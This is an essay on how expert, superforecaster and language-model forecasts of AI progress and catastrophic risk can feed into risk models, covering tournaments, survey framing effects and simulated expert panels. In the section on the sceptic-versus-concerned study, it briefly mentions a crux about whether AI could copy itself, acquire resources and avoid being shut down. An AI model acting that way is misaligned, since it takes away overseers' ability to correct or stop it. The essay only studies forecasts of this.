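The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts about dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Rose Hadshar and the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October 2022. The rules rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

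Experts and superforecasters were far apart on AI. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters. Language models wrote that summary, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also describe a large gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and say that neither group persuaded the other much.

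By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
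| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are only weak evidence that the experts deserve more trust about extinction as well. All four reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models. Counted as a single piece of evidence, they favour the experts' view of AI by less than three to one. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities would make that view about 65 times better supported.

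The choice of questions matters even more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. For example, the experts' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. A modeller who applied Cooke's idea with only the AI questions would favour the experts, but would hardly distinguish between the groups with all 38 resolved questions, on which they were almost equally accurate overall.

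People's accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their views of the long-term risks. Perhaps 38 questions are too few to show a connection, or perhaps predicting a test score two years ahead has little to do with predicting extinction. There is no evidence yet that giving more weight to people with better short-term records would improve a model's estimate of catastrophic risk.

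The results give some practical help with short-term parameters. The median of many forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, so asking several people is worthwhile. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple extension of the current trend, and even the median did not clearly beat it. A modeller who needs next year's figure for a slow-moving quantity may do as well by extending the trend.

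### A panel that answers every month

A tournament shows what people thought at one point in time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a standing panel, LEAP, which the same institute surveys monthly. The panel includes computer scientists, economists and other specialists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the survey of April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming that happens, the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047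 among superforecasters.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40 per cent (0.8 × 0.5). Journalists could easily misreport the result as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

In the next survey, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports, the panel considered a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's probabilities depend heavily on progress up to 2030:

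| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A modeller could enter these numbers directly into a Bayesian network, but they don't show that slowing AI would cut the danger fivefold. A world with rapid progress might also have a fiercer race or weaker laws, and a policy that slowed AI without changing those might reduce the danger by less.

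Some of the panel's short-term medians soon proved too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent a few weeks after the survey closed. A reader of the report noted that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the score is a rough measure.

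Much the same happened with METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete with a given success rate. At 80 per cent, the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would get there in less than six months, so the median forecast implies a sharp slowdown.

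Forecasters also sometimes overestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that many people were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, expecting scores near 90 per cent by the end of 2025. A modeller therefore can't correct expert forecasts by moving every date earlier. All of these checks concern test scores, and no comparable record exists for wages, growth or accidents, which a transition model is meant to explain.

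### How wording moves the answers

The research project AI Impacts has run the largest surveys of AI researchers. More than 2,700 people answered the 2023 survey, and Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median date was 2047. Others were asked about "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their median date was 2116.

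These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. An expected delay in deployment can explain the gap only if many respondents ignored the survey's instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The order of the questions may also have mattered. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, and picturing a difficult job probably leads people to choose a later date.

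A modeller who fitted the speed of automation to these medians from a single survey would get 24 years from 2023 using one question and 93 using the other. The modelled economy would change almost four times as fast in the first case.

Forecasts for the same event also vary with how the question is asked. Some respondents gave the year in which the event's probability would reach 50 per cent, while others gave its probability within a fixed number of years. AI Impacts has found that the fixed-years question tends to produce later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues report a framing effect of 10 to 15 years, which is about as large as the real change of opinion between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier.

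Questions about risk have the same weakness. One group gave a median chance of 5 per cent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group was asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI. Their median was 10 per cent, although the second question covers only some of the ways the first event could happen.

Survey answers can also be misreported. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would eventually choose each of three descriptions of AI progress by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the institute had reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, and the institute agreed to correct this. A forecast of the panel's split can differ from a probability. If everyone is certain to agree in 2030, someone who gives rapid progress a 30 per cent chance expects the share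 choosing it to be either zero or 100 per cent.

Exact wording can also exclude relevant events. The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them, but a modeller interested in whether governments will intervene would want to count it.

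The easiest safeguard is to ask about each important parameter in two ways, with different experts answering each version. If the answers differ, the modeller should run the model with both and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty.

### Two groups that barely moved

People might still disagree widely even with better questions. To find out why, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an eight-week study in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and people in the effective altruism community. Both groups read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent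 31.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

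Existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Severe harm also included a halving of the population or a large fall in well-being.

Some of the small movement had causes other than the debate. Of six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had received after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them.

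One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if this happened, and concerned participants would worry less if it did not. Yet learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent, from 22.7 to an expected 21.5 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and most AI capabilities were weaker cruxes.

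Both groups in the table expect very capable AI this century. If catastrophe requires such AI, the chance of catastrophe once the AI exists is about 0.20 / 0.88 = 23 per cent for the concerned group and 0.0012 / 0.90 = 0.13 per cent for the sceptics. By this rough calculation, nearly all of the gap between their estimates comes from the links after the technology arrives: whether AI systems develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone, how well society responds, and how long all this takes.

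A map can show two people arguing about computer chips that they really disagree about what happens afterwards. But it can't supply evidence about those later links, and most of that evidence won't be available by 2030, so we should expect less of any map meant to settle disputes.

The groups also disagreed about how to reason. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many animal species that died out after humans arrived. Sceptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, and a map of AI risk is made of such arguments. A sceptic could therefore honestly estimate every part of the map and still reject the overall result. Another informative crux was whether others on a participant's own side would change their minds, a variable few modellers would think to include.

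The study's 22 participants were chosen for their strong views, so they disagree more than experts in general do. The more useful result is how little their views changed after dozens of hours of serious effort. Some sceptics also said that even a 1 per cent risk is high, so people who never agree on the probability may still support the same precaution.

### From forecasts to a model's inputs

The tournament's answers have also gone into a model. Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which it released in May 2023, estimates when transformative AI will arrive. Like Cotra's report, it compares the compute that such AI requires with the compute that developers will have. It takes the requirement from scaling laws, the regular pattern by which models improve with more compute, and not from biology. Hadshar and the institute replaced three of its inputs with forecasts from the tournament:

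| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
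| Forecasters' own probability by 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Growth in spending made the most difference. Over ten years, the cost of the largest run grows by a factor of between 19 and 660 in Epoch AI's range, and between 1.9 and 2.8 in the superforecasters' range. The superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already lower than Epoch AI's estimate for 2023.

The tournament's questions only loosely matched the parameters. For algorithmic progress, it asked how efficiently developers could train a system to classify pictures. Some forecasters expected slow progress because researchers seemed to have lost interest in that problem, which was a good reason for their answer but doesn't justify expecting slow progress in language models. The ranges are also not directly comparable, because Epoch AI's cover 80 per cent of the probability and the tournament's cover 90 per cent.

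The last two rows of the table are the most revealing. Hadshar calculated a 53 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070 from the superforecasters' inputs, but when the institute asked them directly, their median was 3.75 per cent. They answered as if they gave the model a 7 per cent chance of being right (3.75 / 53) and thought transformative AI impossible otherwise. For the experts, the implied chance that the model is right is about 25 per cent.

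Part of the difference may come from definitions. The direct question defined transformative AI by its effect: a year in which world output is more than 15 per cent above its previous peak. In the model, enough compute leads directly to transformative AI, with no steps for regulation, slow adoption or tasks that hold back growth. Someone could therefore expect enough compute to be available and still doubt, without contradiction, that output will grow that much.

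Calling 2065 the superforecasters' forecast would be misleading, and Hadshar warns against it. A modeller who borrows parameters from experts should also ask them to estimate the final result. If their estimate is far from the model's, then the experts, the model or both are wrong about the structure, and more careful estimates of the inputs will not fix that.

### Language models as experts

Because human panels are slow, researchers have tried replacing them with language models. Lorenz and Fritz give one model several personas, such as different kinds of security specialist. Each persona estimates a quantity and writes down its reasons. Another copy of the model summarises the answers, and the personas then revise their estimates.

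To test the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz used three collections of hacking tasks on which other researchers had measured many AI agents. They hid one agent's success rate and asked five personas to estimate it from the rest. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and tasks, the estimates lost most of their accuracy, so they depended on the models' knowledge of the agents, not just on patterns in the numbers.

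This is good evidence that language models can estimate a missing value among known ones. Transition models usually need values outside the known range, and the results were weaker there. On one collection, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the personas had seen. The personas' ranges were also too narrow, containing the true value in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases. Lorenz and Fritz say the ranges shouldn't be read as calibrated, but a modeller who entered them into a simulation would be treating them as if they were.

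Comparisons with human panels have given similar results. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts estimated the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. On average, their answers were within 6 per cent of the human experts', and none was more than 15 per cent away. But the simulated experts' answers varied less from one another than the human experts' did, and they expressed uncertainty less consistently. The human experts' estimates of risk rose steadily as AI became able to solve harder tasks, whereas the simulated experts' estimates sometimes fell.

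Language models can also agree with people and still be wrong. They learn from what experts write, so they may repeat experts' mistakes. The human panels in these studies were estimating things that nobody has observed, so they could be wrong too.

The lack of variety limits how much a larger panel helps. If each estimate has the same error variance, and the errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, then averaging n estimates is as good as having this many independent experts:

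n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If five human experts' errors have a correlation of 0.2, the five are equivalent to about 2.8 independent experts. With a correlation of 0.8, five personas of one AI model would be equivalent to about 1.2, and a thousand to only 1.25. These correlations are invented, but personas with the same training data probably share many errors. Using models from different companies would help more than adding personas, provided their errors differ.

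AI has become very good at ordinary forecasting. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The 0.26-point lead is far too small to rule out chance.

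Live contests like these are stronger evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews several claims that AI had matched superforecasters and warns that a system searching the web for information about a past question can come across the answer.

The parameters of a transition model are mostly conditional probabilities, such as the chance of widespread unemployment if AI can do half of office tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Specialists thought AI had since improved on conditional questions but was still behind the best superforecasters. Winning the Metaculus Cup is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can estimate the probabilities in a Bayesian network.

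One clear advantage of language models over a human panel is that a modeller can question them again at almost no cost. Lorenz and Fritz found that their simulated panel disagreed systematically with human experts in a ransomware study. They read the reasons the personas gave and traced the disagreement to an ambiguous question. When they clarified it and ran the panel again, the estimates became consistent. They could also add new observations to an old study of rising sea levels without reassembling its experts.

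This makes language models most useful before human experts are consulted. A modeller can have them estimate all 100 parameters, vary each one to see which change the result, and find the questions that personas interpret differently. The human panel can then spend its expensive hours on the ten or so parameters that matter most. The modeller should keep a record of the reasons and instructions behind every machine estimate, which the QURI map's ratings lack.
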